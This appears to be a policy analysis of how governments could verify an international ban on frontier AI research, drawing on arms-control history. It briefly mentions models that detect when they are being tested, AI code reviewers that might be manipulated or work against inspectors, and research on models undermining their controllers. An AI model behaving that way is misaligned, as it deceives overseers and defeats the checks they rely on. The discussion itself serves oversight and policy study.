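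The planners find this tolerable because the covert project would be far behind the legal ones. According to Astral Codex Ten, they calculate that it would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion (AI systems rapidly improving their successors) and gain a decisive advantage. Their estimate that a tenfold cut in compute slows such progress about sixfold provides a rough check. If half the world's compute goes to AI research, a covert project with 1.5 million H100-equivalents has about 1/67 as much compute as that research. If the same relationship holds for a cut that large, the project's progress would be about 26 times slower, or between 10 and 44 times slower using the planners' 80% interval.

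The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members had different intuitions about covert projects, and that much of their uncertainty about the slowdown comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now. The rough check also ignores algorithms that the covert project learns from others, which could be most of its algorithms under Plan A.

The same estimates are much less reassuring for a halt. At half speed, 1.5 million H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit, in about 22 minutes and 10^26 in a day and a half. Even 200,000 would reach the limit in less than three hours. Under Plan A, the hidden project would compete with legal projects that had far more compute and kept improving. A halt would stop the legal projects, so the hidden one could overtake them even if it progressed slowly.

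An earlier agreement would leave fewer chips to hide. If the world had 20 million H100-equivalents, 0.1% would be 20,000, which could still perform 10^24 FLOP in a little over a day. But inspectors would have a reasonable chance of finding a 20,000-chip site. If the owner split the chips among smaller sites, inspectors would have to rely more on purchase records and informants.

Algorithmic progress would gradually remove even that advantage. Astral Codex Ten predicts that agreements between countries that don't trust each other will become impossible once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous model, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. By then, the large training run in the earlier table might need no more chips than the validation stage does now.

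A halt would also make the validation stage harder to detect, because a covert project aiming for only 10^24 FLOP could use much smaller tests, which would leave little more physical trace than the first small experiment. Only the final training run would be reasonably likely to be detected through its power use, heat and chip purchases, and only while it still required thousands of chips. To find the research earlier, a government would need evidence from the researchers or from their code and records.

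## Monitoring researchers, code and publications

Most AI research is hard to detect from satellite images or electricity records, but researchers talk to colleagues, keep notes and write code. To check compliance with a research ban, governments could question researchers, put inspectors in their offices, read their code or pay people who report violations. These methods need less new technology than most ways of monitoring chips, but they are more intrusive. They also work much better on known companies than on secret projects.

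### Scher's 28 mechanisms

The most detailed list of options comes from Scher, who describes 28 mechanisms and groups them by what they target.

| Target | Number | Ranked highest | Other examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers | Intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, sting operations |
| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | Automated code review | Resident auditors, software that monitors work devices, advance review of research plans |
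| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs for new methods | Monitoring requests to AI models, lists of approved models |
| Spread of dangerous models and knowledge | 3 | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research | Protecting model weights, algorithms and data |

Five of the 28, including all three in the last row, aren't verification in the usual sense. For example, a president could publicly order officials to have nothing to do with secret AI projects. The order wouldn't show other governments whether such a project existed, but it might make one less likely.

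Scher considers three kinds of violator. A state project would be very good at secrecy and might have its own hidden data centres. A known company, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, would be very good at AI but generally obey the law. Academics and other small independent groups would have few resources, so they would probably make progress slowly unless they found a new approach to AI.

The ranking is informal. Scher weighed each mechanism's drawbacks, such as lost privacy and engineering work, against how well it might work on these violators. He didn't test any of the mechanisms and describes the paper as early work. The next table covers five of the mechanisms. Its entries are also rough judgements, because nobody has measured how often any of these methods would catch a banned AI project.

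| Mechanism | What governments would see | What a clean result proves | Who could go unnoticed | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower rewards and asylum | Reports from insiders | Very little, because people stay silent for many reasons | Small, loyal teams, especially in a state project | Low |
| Interviews | Researchers' accounts of their own work | That the people interviewed gave plausible answers | Anyone not on the interview list | Moderate, or high with lie detectors |
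| Resident inspectors | Daily work and records at a declared site | That large-scale banned research there is unlikely | State projects and independent groups elsewhere | High for staff and trade secrets |
| Automated code review | Code, experiment logs and research documents | That the software recognised nothing forbidden in the files it read | Anyone outside the declared organisations | Moderate, if people see only the suspicious cases |
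| Monitoring requests to AI models | Prompts, use of tools and outputs | That monitored models probably did no obvious banned research | Anyone with unmonitored chips and a capable model | Very high, because it covers ordinary users |

### Whistleblowers

Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would probably be the best way to find covert projects. He suggests anonymous reporting channels and large rewards, modelled on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which offers 10 to 30% of the money collected in sanctions and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A secret government project might never pay a fine, so other governments would have to fund the reward. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, since a reward would be of little use to a whistleblower in prison.

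The chance of a report depends heavily on how many people know about the project. If each of N insiders has an independent chance p of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p at 1%, the chance is about 10% for a project with ten insiders, 63% for one with a hundred, and almost 100% for one with a thousand. Real insiders aren't independent, because a government would choose people it trusted and they would all fear the same punishment. Still, the formula shows why a large secret project is riskier than a small one. If AI agents took over the research, other governments would be less likely to learn of a secret project, because fewer people would be in a position to report it.

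OpenAI already has a channel of this kind. Since April 2024, its employees have been able to raise concerns anonymously at any hour, and OpenAI recognises their right to go to government agencies. But the company's own compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, and the agencies it lists are all American. An employee who thought the company and the US government were breaking an agreement together would need an international channel.

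Inspectors would also need a way to follow up a report. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member state demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another, which has no right to refuse. No state has ever used this power. Scher suggests that inspectors looking for AI research could get search warrants from an international judge whose appointment the host country had approved. Researchers usually write down their ideas and results, so a search could find good evidence if inspectors knew where to look.

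### Interviews and the number of people to watch

The Chemical Weapons Convention also gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Under an AI agreement, inspectors could ask researchers what they had worked on since the ban began. Scher suggests that the researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. This would protect the researcher, but someone working on a secret government project is unlikely to admit it in front of that government's officials.

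Lie detectors wouldn't solve this. The CIA and the National Security Agency require their staff to take polygraph tests, but scientists haven't established that the tests are reliable for screening. Suppose that 70 out of 70,000 researchers are breaking the ban, and that a test catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. It would flag 56 violators and about 7,000 innocent people. Scher would use such a weak signal only as a reason to investigate further, but investigating 7,000 people would be a huge intrusion.

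The number of people governments would have to watch depends on whom they count. A list of key researchers might have only a few hundred names. The leading AI companies have thousands of technical staff, and about 70,000 people attend AI conferences. Including every software engineer and every employee of an AI chip company would bring the total to tens of millions. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate.

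If one interviewer could see 200 people a year, interviewing 20 million people annually would take 100,000 interviewers. Interviewing 70,000 would take 350, which is manageable for an agreement between major powers. But a conference list includes many students and people working on unrelated topics, and it may leave out company researchers who no longer publish. The list of a few hundred would be the easiest to manage and the least intrusive, but officials would have to know in advance who would have the important ideas. Someone who discovered a completely new approach to AI might not be on any list.

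A ban could still have a large effect without catching everyone. Scher guesses that if governments made frontier AI research a crime, total effort on it would fall to 1–10% of its previous level, because most people would obey the law and investors would pull out. He calls this figure speculative. If algorithms had been improving threefold a year and progress is proportional to effort, cutting effort to 10% would make a tenfold safety margin last about 21 years instead of about two.

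The benefit would be smaller if today's researchers duplicate much of each other's work. If λ, Whitfill and Wu's exponent for wasted effort, is 0.5 instead of 1, the same cut would make a tenfold margin last a little under seven years, still more than three times as long as without the ban.

Most of this slowdown comes from people's fear of their own government's police, so it doesn't depend much on international inspectors. But that fear doesn't deter researchers whose government has ordered them to break the ban. The remaining 1 to 10% could consist mainly of covert state projects, which would worry other governments most.

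### Resident inspectors and automated code review

Known companies are much easier to monitor because inspectors can work on site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher proposes similar auditors for the AI organisations most likely to do restricted research. The auditors' job would be harder in one respect, because they would also have to judge whether a training method was new and whether it mattered, while nuclear inspectors can compare a plant with detailed safety rules.

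A few inspectors can't read everything that thousands of employees and their AI agents write, which is one reason to automate the work. Scher ranks automated code review above resident auditors. An AI system would read an organisation's code, experiment logs and research documents, and report only possible violations to inspectors. For instance, it might report that a file contained a new training algorithm without revealing the rest of the file.

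Inspectors would need proof that the AI system had reviewed everything it was supposed to. They would also need to know that it was competent, that nobody could manipulate it and that it wasn't working against them. A system that can recognise a valuable new training method probably has some of the skills needed to invent one, so the agreement might depend on the kind of AI it was meant to restrict.

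False alarms could also be a problem. If employees and agents at a large company made 10,000 code changes a day, a reviewer that wrongly flagged 1% of them would produce 100 false alarms daily. Inspectors could reduce the load by requiring researchers to register their plans in advance. This would prevent some accidental violations, and anyone who bypassed the register would find it harder to claim an honest mistake. However, researchers often can't predict what a project will lead to.

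Governments could also test each company's models for unexplained improvements. If compute and research were both restricted, capabilities should hardly rise, so a sudden gain would suggest that someone had broken a rule. Because this method checks the results of research instead of the research itself, it would be useful where inspectors had little access to a company's daily work. But inspectors would still need access to the model, and some models can now detect when they are being tested. Scher therefore regards an unexplained gain as a reason to investigate further, not as proof.

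Close monitoring could make AI companies unpleasant places to work. Scher's options include software that records what employees do on work devices, and secure rooms where personal phones aren't allowed. He warns that governments could misuse some of the mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Whistleblower channels carry little of this risk, which is another reason to start with them.

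### Monitoring requests to AI models

As AI agents do more of the research, their instructions become useful evidence. Scher's classifiers would look for restricted research in the tools a model uses as well as in its prompts and answers. An agent's record may be more complete than a human researcher's, because a person can think about an algorithm without writing anything down.

The drawback is that the classifiers would have to scan everyone's requests, even though most people who ask an AI model about their health, job or homework have nothing to do with AI research. Automated screening limits how much other people see, but users would have to trust that the government wasn't searching for anything else. Even perfect screening would cover only requests run on monitored chips.

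One alternative is to stop anyone from developing models that can do AI research. For example, Scher suggests capping code at 5% of a new model's training data and requiring the finished model to score below some limit on tests of AI research. Inspectors can't yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do, so a low score wouldn't prove that the model can't do AI research. The rule would also come late, because AI agents already do some of the research at OpenAI.

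For existing models, governments would have to rely on companies to keep the weights secure. Scher doubts that company security could withstand a determined state. A covert project with a stolen model and some unmonitored chips could use the model as research labour and the chips to run experiments. The five mechanisms would probably not reveal the project unless someone involved disclosed it.

### Whole-lab inspection

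AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (August 2026) is more optimistic. It argues that the United States and China could slow AI development without waiting for better monitoring technology. Each would let the other's inspectors into its leading AI companies, an arrangement the commentary calls whole-lab inspection.

The inspectors would have broad physical access and could question employees. They could read, but not change, the company's messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. According to the commentary, most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of their experiments, so granting access might mostly involve sharing permissions. Inspectors could use AI agents to search the records for possible violations.

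With this access, inspectors could enforce fairly detailed rules. To prevent AI systems from rapidly improving their successors, inspectors could check what the largest computing jobs were for, limit how long agents worked without supervision, and stop agents from starting training runs. They could also measure how much a model improved during post-training and block its release if the gain was too large. Training for better safety or for narrow uses such as medicine could continue.

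For known companies, the claim that this needs no new technology is largely convincing. Scher also thinks interviews would be easy to introduce, while many ways of monitoring chips need years of development. But checking the largest jobs first would miss a lot of algorithmic research. About half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed no more than eight H100s, or 0.008% of the chips at a company with 100,000. To find experiments that small, inspectors would have to understand the code and the conversations around it, and they would probably depend on automated review, whose reliability is still in doubt.

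AI Frontiers compares the inspectors to the Americans and Russians who visited each other's bases for more than two decades to count nuclear warheads. The comparison supports the idea that rivals can accept intrusive visits. It is less helpful for judging what inspectors could find, because a warhead is a countable object, while a research result may be a few lines of code or an idea in someone's head.

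The proposal is weakest against projects outside the known companies. AI Frontiers proposes finding these by tracking chips. The two countries would audit chip manufacturers, compare sales with the computing power companies had declared, and also check satellite images and electricity records. This could expose a hidden data centre with tens of thousands of chips. It would be much less reliable for finding clusters of eight or sixteen chips, which are enough for many experiments, and the evidence on smuggling shows that investigators often can't follow a chip after its sale.

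Even a large project might stay hidden if the AI Futures Project is right about how much compute China could divert. Inspectors in known Chinese companies might notice if many of the best researchers left, but they would have no access to the researchers' new workplace.

Whole-lab inspection could also help a covert project, because each government would see the other's best algorithms and could pass them to its own secret researchers. AI Frontiers replies that little would change, since states can already easily steal companies' secrets through bribery or hacking. That seems plausible for today's methods, but if inspectors report new discoveries as they happen, a covert project would receive them faster and with less risk than by stealing them.

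These problems matter less for a slowdown than for a ban that must hold for decades. If the main danger comes from the largest companies automating their own research over the next few years, inspectors in those companies could reduce it considerably. According to AI Frontiers, this would leave many years to develop better verification. Algorithmic progress could shorten that time by allowing smaller hidden projects to build dangerous systems.

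### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators a limited version of this kind of access. The evaluators were looking for risks from the companies' models, not for banned research, but their experience gives some idea of what a resident inspector could learn.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team of six from METR. The team received company laptops, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September, but OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, describes narrower arrangements. OpenAI chose METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire for these assessments.

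Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project on whether models try to undermine the people and systems controlling them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. The table compares these two teams' terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
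|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to that of the company's risk teams | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| Limits on publication | No company veto, but redactions in set categories | Redactions of confidential information, with special rules for what employees say | Redactions, and no results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

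Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and any request for further access, but Transluce can publicly report what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. An unredacted report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Apollo's contact with employees is also limited. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal Slack messages, and that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI answered that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist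 for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo explaining that it can still say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. He welcomes the programme but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise. A similar rule would make interviews much less useful to a treaty inspector, because a company that had broken the agreement could refuse to confirm what its employees had said.

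METR's work at Anthropic produced the first substantial results. Between August and October, METR spent eleven weeks there with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple was 1.3 or 3.

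That uncertainty would be a problem for an agreement to slow AI progress by a set amount. Even with Anthropic cooperating, METR couldn't determine whether progress had accelerated slightly or tripled. A ban on specific activities might be easier to check, because inspectors could look for a forbidden experiment without estimating the overall rate of progress.

Access also let METR form its own view of Anthropic's safety claims. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed their early-warning threshold.

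METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, a broader right than it had described in October. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster.

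Governments would face the same conflict under a research ban, because the details that best show what a laboratory has been doing may also help someone else do it. Inspectors could keep those details to themselves and publish only a verdict, but a rival government would then have to trust them. If it sent its own inspectors, as AI Frontiers proposes, it would learn the details anyway.

### Controlling publication

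Governments could also learn from what researchers publish. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, collects and analyses scientific papers, and Scher suggests monitoring public AI research in the same way. This would find people who defied the ban openly, perhaps because they disagreed with it. It wouldn't directly reveal secret research, although it can be a clue when researchers suddenly stop publishing.

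The best-known example is from nuclear physics. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues to keep quiet about nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms, in case their results helped Germany build a bomb. A group in Paris published anyway. In 1940 American physicists organised a more effective system, and journals began to hold back papers on fission.

Early in 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked through foreign journals and noticed that the papers on fission had stopped. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin that April, urging him to start a bomb project. Soviet spies had already obtained reports on the British programme, so it is hard to say how much his letter mattered. Still, the attempt to hide the research had revealed its importance to a careful reader.

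The silence was revealing because physicists had previously published freely. Leading AI companies already keep many of their methods secret, so one more missing paper would reveal little. If an agreement banned publication everywhere, silence would be even weaker evidence, because honest and dishonest laboratories would all stop publishing. Governments would lose a source of evidence, but a covert project would also have fewer new ideas to copy.

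American law offers two models for a publication ban. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design is classified from the moment it exists, a principle known as "born secret". The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is narrower and lets the government block the publication of patent applications that could harm national security. For AI, Scher suggests that high-risk researchers submit their results for review before publishing, and that software make the first check. Computer scientists often develop their code in public repositories, and these researchers would have to stop doing so for sensitive work.

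Reviewing papers is easier than monitoring unpublished research, since researchers submit their papers to the reviewers. But it shows only that the submitted papers contained nothing the reviewers considered forbidden. It also limits scientists' freedom to criticise and build on one another's work, including work on AI safety. Algorithms are hard to keep secret because they can be so small. Scher therefore expects secrecy to delay covert projects at first, but not to give lasting assurance that they haven't advanced.

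Withholding results is also different from stopping research. For example, two American AI companies might find weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet (the mathematics that keeps information secure), and their government might ask them to pause such work.

If the companies kept the details to themselves, outsiders could see that the findings remained unpublished but couldn't tell from this whether the research was continuing. Even a brief announcement that the weaknesses existed would alert other researchers that there was something to find, much as the missing papers alerted Flyorov.

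A pause would also carry a risk, because discoveries may not stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If the two companies stopped, others might find the same weaknesses and exploit them before anyone had repaired the vulnerable systems. An international ban would in principle bind those others too, but each government would need a way to verify that they had stopped.

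## What happened when weapons research was banned

Governments have tried several times to stop a weapon before anyone built it, and some of their bans covered research. The closest precedents for a ban on AI research are the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the Biological Weapons Convention, the terms the United Nations imposed on Iraq in 1991 and one section of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Two of the four went badly wrong, in opposite ways. Despite the convention, the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years while other governments knew little about it, and the United States invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that no longer existed.

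### A ban that began at field testing

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited systems for shooting down long-range nuclear missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union could each keep a small number of interceptors at fixed sites on land. In Article V, they also agreed not to "develop, test, or deploy" systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. Neither country could send inspectors to the other. Each used its own satellites, radars and other equipment, which the treaty calls "national technical means", to check the other's compliance, and promised not to interfere with the other's equipment.

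The treaty didn't define "develop". Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, explained the word to the Senate Armed Services Committee in July 1972, in a statement reproduced by the Office of Technology Assessment. The ban began when a country started field-testing a prototype or a "breadboard model", a rough working assembly of the parts. Everything before that, including laboratory tests, remained legal. Smith said the Soviet delegation understood the word the same way.

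He also explained that an important consideration in the definition was that early stages such as laboratory testing "would pose problems for verification by National Technical Means". A satellite can photograph a test range but not the inside of a laboratory. The Soviet delegation had told the Americans that May that national means were good enough to identify each side's test ranges.

Verification probably wasn't the only reason, because both governments had research they wanted to continue. American negotiators had instructions to seek limits on future weapons, such as lasers, but to avoid discussing them in detail because the research was secret. An AI agreement would have the same difficulty, because anyone who read a precise list of banned training methods would learn which methods work.

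The United States caught the Soviet Union committing the kind of violation the treaty was designed to expose. In 1983 it announced that the Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The treaty required early-warning radars to be on the edge of the country and face outwards, and this one was far inland. Radars of that size take years to build, so the Americans found it before it could operate. In 1989 the Soviet Union offered to dismantle it.

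The boundary between research and development caused much more trouble. In March 1983 President Reagan announced the programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative, which was supposed to protect the whole country from missiles. The Pentagon planned fifteen major experiments and said all of them complied with the treaty. It accepted Smith's definition of development, but argued that the devices it wanted to test outdoors were "adjuncts" or parts of components, and that the treaty covered only complete components.

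One of the experiments would have put optical sensors on an aircraft to watch missile tests. It was legal only if the sensors counted as an adjunct rather than a component. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that anyone who accepted the Pentagon's reading of the key terms could reasonably call the programme compliant, but that a different reading could lead to the opposite answer.

Some of the Pentagon's arguments also depended on facts that the Soviet Union couldn't check. The Pentagon defended a later plan to test a laser in space partly by saying that the laser turned too slowly to follow a passing missile. Only someone who examined the hardware could have confirmed this or found out how quickly engineers could change it. An AI company might similarly say that its new training method was for a narrow application and wouldn't help a general model.

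In October 1985 the Reagan administration went further and claimed that lasers and other new technologies were exempt from the limits on development and testing. All but one of the treaty's American negotiators rejected this reading. The administration then agreed to follow the traditional reading for the time being, but still maintained that the new one was justified.

For a while, the Soviet Union also sought a ban on research on space weapons. According to the U.S. State Department's *Paper Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency*, the idea lacked political credibility in the West, and in spring 1986 Soviet negotiators dropped the words "scientific research" from their proposal. The new version would have allowed work up to the construction of mockups or models, so even the side that wanted a stricter treaty had moved its proposed limit towards things that others could see.

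The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in June 2002, according to NTI. Its parties could accept unrestricted laboratory research because a national missile defence would still need years of visible construction afterwards. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to allow small experiments and forbid large training runs. But an AI developer that finds a better method in a small experiment can use it in its next training run, perhaps within weeks.

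In the 1963 test ban, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Small underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes at a distance, and the governments couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow in doubtful cases. They moved their tests underground and went on developing new weapons.

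### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in April 1972 and in force since 1975, was much more ambitious. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. They may still study dangerous germs and grow them to make vaccines, so whether work is legal often depends on its purpose. The convention did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected another could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

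The Soviet government was expanding its biological weapons programme when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) places the decision to expand between 1969 and 1971, around the time President Nixon ended the American programme. Soviet work on biological weapons since the 1920s had used germs found in nature, but the new programme used genetic engineering to make strains better suited to war. Soviet biology had fallen behind, and scientists who wanted the new techniques found that a military purpose was a good way to get them.

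Much of the work took place under civilian cover. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and factories. Some belonged to the Academy of Sciences or to the agriculture and health ministries, and others to Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. From outside, a laboratory that grows anthrax for a vaccine looks much like one that grows it for a bomb. Satellites could find the buildings, but the convention gave nobody the right to inspect them and establish their purpose.

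One conspicuous physical clue came in 1979, when anthrax killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city with a military biological facility. The CIA blamed weapons research, while the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, the dispute ended only in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The deaths were not enough to prove a violation to people who couldn't investigate the site.

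Other governments learnt how big the programme was from people who had worked in it. The two most important, according to a University of Maryland presentation (2013), were Vladimir Pasechnik and Ken Alibek. Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's four major research institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, defected in 1992. The obituary *Vladimir Pasechnik* (Wright, 2001) reports that Pasechnik described a network of secret laboratories with several thousand scientists and technicians. Alibek's memoir, *Biohazard*, puts the number of sites at more than forty.

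The deception continued after it was exposed. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that senior Soviet officials, including the foreign and defence ministers, discussed how to maintain it after Pasechnik had left. One of them, Lev Zaikov, sent President Gorbachev a memo about biological weapons in May 1990. American and British experts visited four of the sites in early 1991, but their hosts stuck to the cover story. In 1992 the new Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, publicly admitted the violation and ordered the work to stop.

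The history is incomplete. Zilinskas points out that the Soviet government's documents are still secret, and that the scientists who talked came from the civilian side and weren't cleared to know about decisions at the top. Russian officials have since gone back to saying that the programme was defensive, and the military institutes remain closed to outsiders.

The programme gives a rough test of how far governments can rely on whistleblowers. Suppose it had 3,000 insiders and none of them exposed it between 1972 and 1989. A secret shared by that many people has an even chance of lasting 17 years if each person's chance of exposing it is about 1 in 74,000 a year. The earlier example of a covert AI project assumed a chance of 1 in 100. At that rate, a project with 3,000 insiders would almost certainly be exposed within a year.

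The comparison exaggerates the loyalty of Soviet staff. Many presumably didn't know the purpose of their work, few could travel abroad, and minor leaks may be recorded only in secret files. AI researchers are much freer to move and talk. But a state that wanted to hide an AI project could impose many of the same restrictions, and the project might need far fewer people. At the Soviet rate, a project with 300 insiders would have about a 0.4% chance of exposure each year. I wouldn't use that as a forecast, but it is a reason to doubt the more reassuring figure.

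Human sources also make mistakes. Zilinskas describes how German intelligence officers collected information on the earlier Soviet programme from prisoners of war after 1941, and gave it to the Americans when they were captured themselves. Much of it was useful, but some was wrong. Many Soviet officials also wrongly believed that the Americans had secretly kept their own programme, until a delegation visited American sites in December 1991 and found no sign of one.

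### Iraq after 1991

Iraq is the best case for judging what determined inspectors can do. After the Gulf War, Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and everything related to nuclear weapons. The terms covered research and development facilities as well as the weapons. A new UN commission, UNSCOM, oversaw most of this, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handled the nuclear part. Their inspectors could in principle go anywhere, take samples, copy documents and interview staff. No sovereign state had voluntarily accepted such broad terms, and Iraq accepted them only after losing the war.

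The IAEA inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites for years before the Gulf War but missed a large weapons programme. Part of it was at the site its inspectors visited, in buildings they had no right to enter. In 1991 an Iraqi defector described a secret project to enrich uranium with large electromagnets, a method from the 1940s that Western experts had considered obsolete. Inspectors searched for the equipment and photographed some of it on trucks as Iraqi soldiers tried to move it out of reach.

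The inspectors found the best evidence of weapon design in documents. In September 1991 a team led by David Kay searched offices in Baghdad and found records of the nuclear programme, including a progress report on work towards a bomb. Iraqi guards surrounded the team in a car park for four days before letting it leave with the documents. Satellites had not shown that Iraqi scientists were designing a nuclear weapon, but the scientists' own records did. This supports Scher's view that a search could find good evidence of banned AI research if inspectors knew which office to search.

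The biological programme took longer to uncover. In 1991 inspectors visited al-Hakam, Iraq's main plant for producing anthrax and botulinum toxin, but were told that it made protein for animal feed. Over the next few years UNSCOM interviewed staff and asked foreign companies what they had sold to Iraq. It learnt that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient used to culture bacteria, which was far more than its hospitals could use. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for weapons, but denied having filled any weapons with them.

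Five weeks later Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. The Iraqi government evidently expected him to talk. It admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, and revealed a crash plan to build a nuclear bomb from reactor fuel that was under IAEA safeguards. It also led inspectors to more than half a million pages of documents in boxes on a chicken farm, and blamed Kamel for hiding them.

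Inspectors had used import figures and interviews to force Iraq's main admission about its biological programme before Kamel defected. His defection, which is often credited with exposing the programme, brought out much of what Iraq was still holding back. Algorithmic research has no good equivalent of the growth medium as a clue. Making anthrax by the tonne requires tonnes of purchased nutrients, but a researcher can test many AI training methods on the same few chips.

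Kamel also told the inspectors that he had ordered the destruction of all the banned weapons, but this claim attracted less attention. Iraq had in fact destroyed much of its stock in 1991, but it did so in secret and kept poor records, so it had little to show when inspectors later asked for proof. It had also lied so often that few people believed it when it told the truth.

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and didn't return for four years. In their absence, intelligence agencies relied on old suspicions, ambiguous purchases and a few human sources. One source, an Iraqi engineer in Germany known as "Curveball", invented a story about mobile biological laboratories. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded, with some dissent on the nuclear question, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear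 programme.

New inspections began that November. By March 2003 the IAEA had reported finding no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, but the United States and its allies invaded. The Iraq Survey Group, which they sent to find the weapons, reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no significant stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. Saddam Hussein seems to have deliberately left some doubt about this, partly because he feared Iran.

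Scher suggests that intelligence agencies could look for covert AI research much as they once looked for secret weapons programmes, and cites the 2004 British inquiry into intelligence on weapons of mass destruction. That inquiry followed the intelligence failure in Iraq, but it also described successes, such as the exposure of A. Q. Khan's network, which sold uranium enrichment equipment. However, Khan's customers needed thousands of precisely made parts, and agencies could follow the shipments.

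### The ban on nuclear computer models

The Iran deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, came closest to banning a purely intellectual activity. China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and Iran concluded it in July 2015. Section T of its first annex forbids Iran to design, develop, acquire or use computer models that simulate nuclear explosive devices. The section also covers certain explosives, cameras and neutron sources that a weapon designer might use.

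Some of these items have civilian uses, so Section T allowed them if the deal's joint commission approved and the work was monitored. This exception was for non-nuclear work and didn't apply to computer models. MEMRI's *How Iran Deceived the U.S. Intelligence Community*, which is hostile to the deal, overstates the exception by claiming that it let Iran develop a nuclear explosive device under certain conditions. Section T's arrangement was similar to the MIRI draft's division between controlled and banned research.

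Negotiators had a reason to include computer models. The IAEA had spent years investigating whether Iran's nuclear programme had "possible military dimensions", and settled the question only in a final assessment in 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Nuclear Program*. The IAEA concluded that Iran had modelled nuclear explosive devices before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009, although the calculations were incomplete and fragmented. Inspectors hadn't discovered the models during ordinary visits, and much of the IAEA's information came from documents that other governments had obtained.

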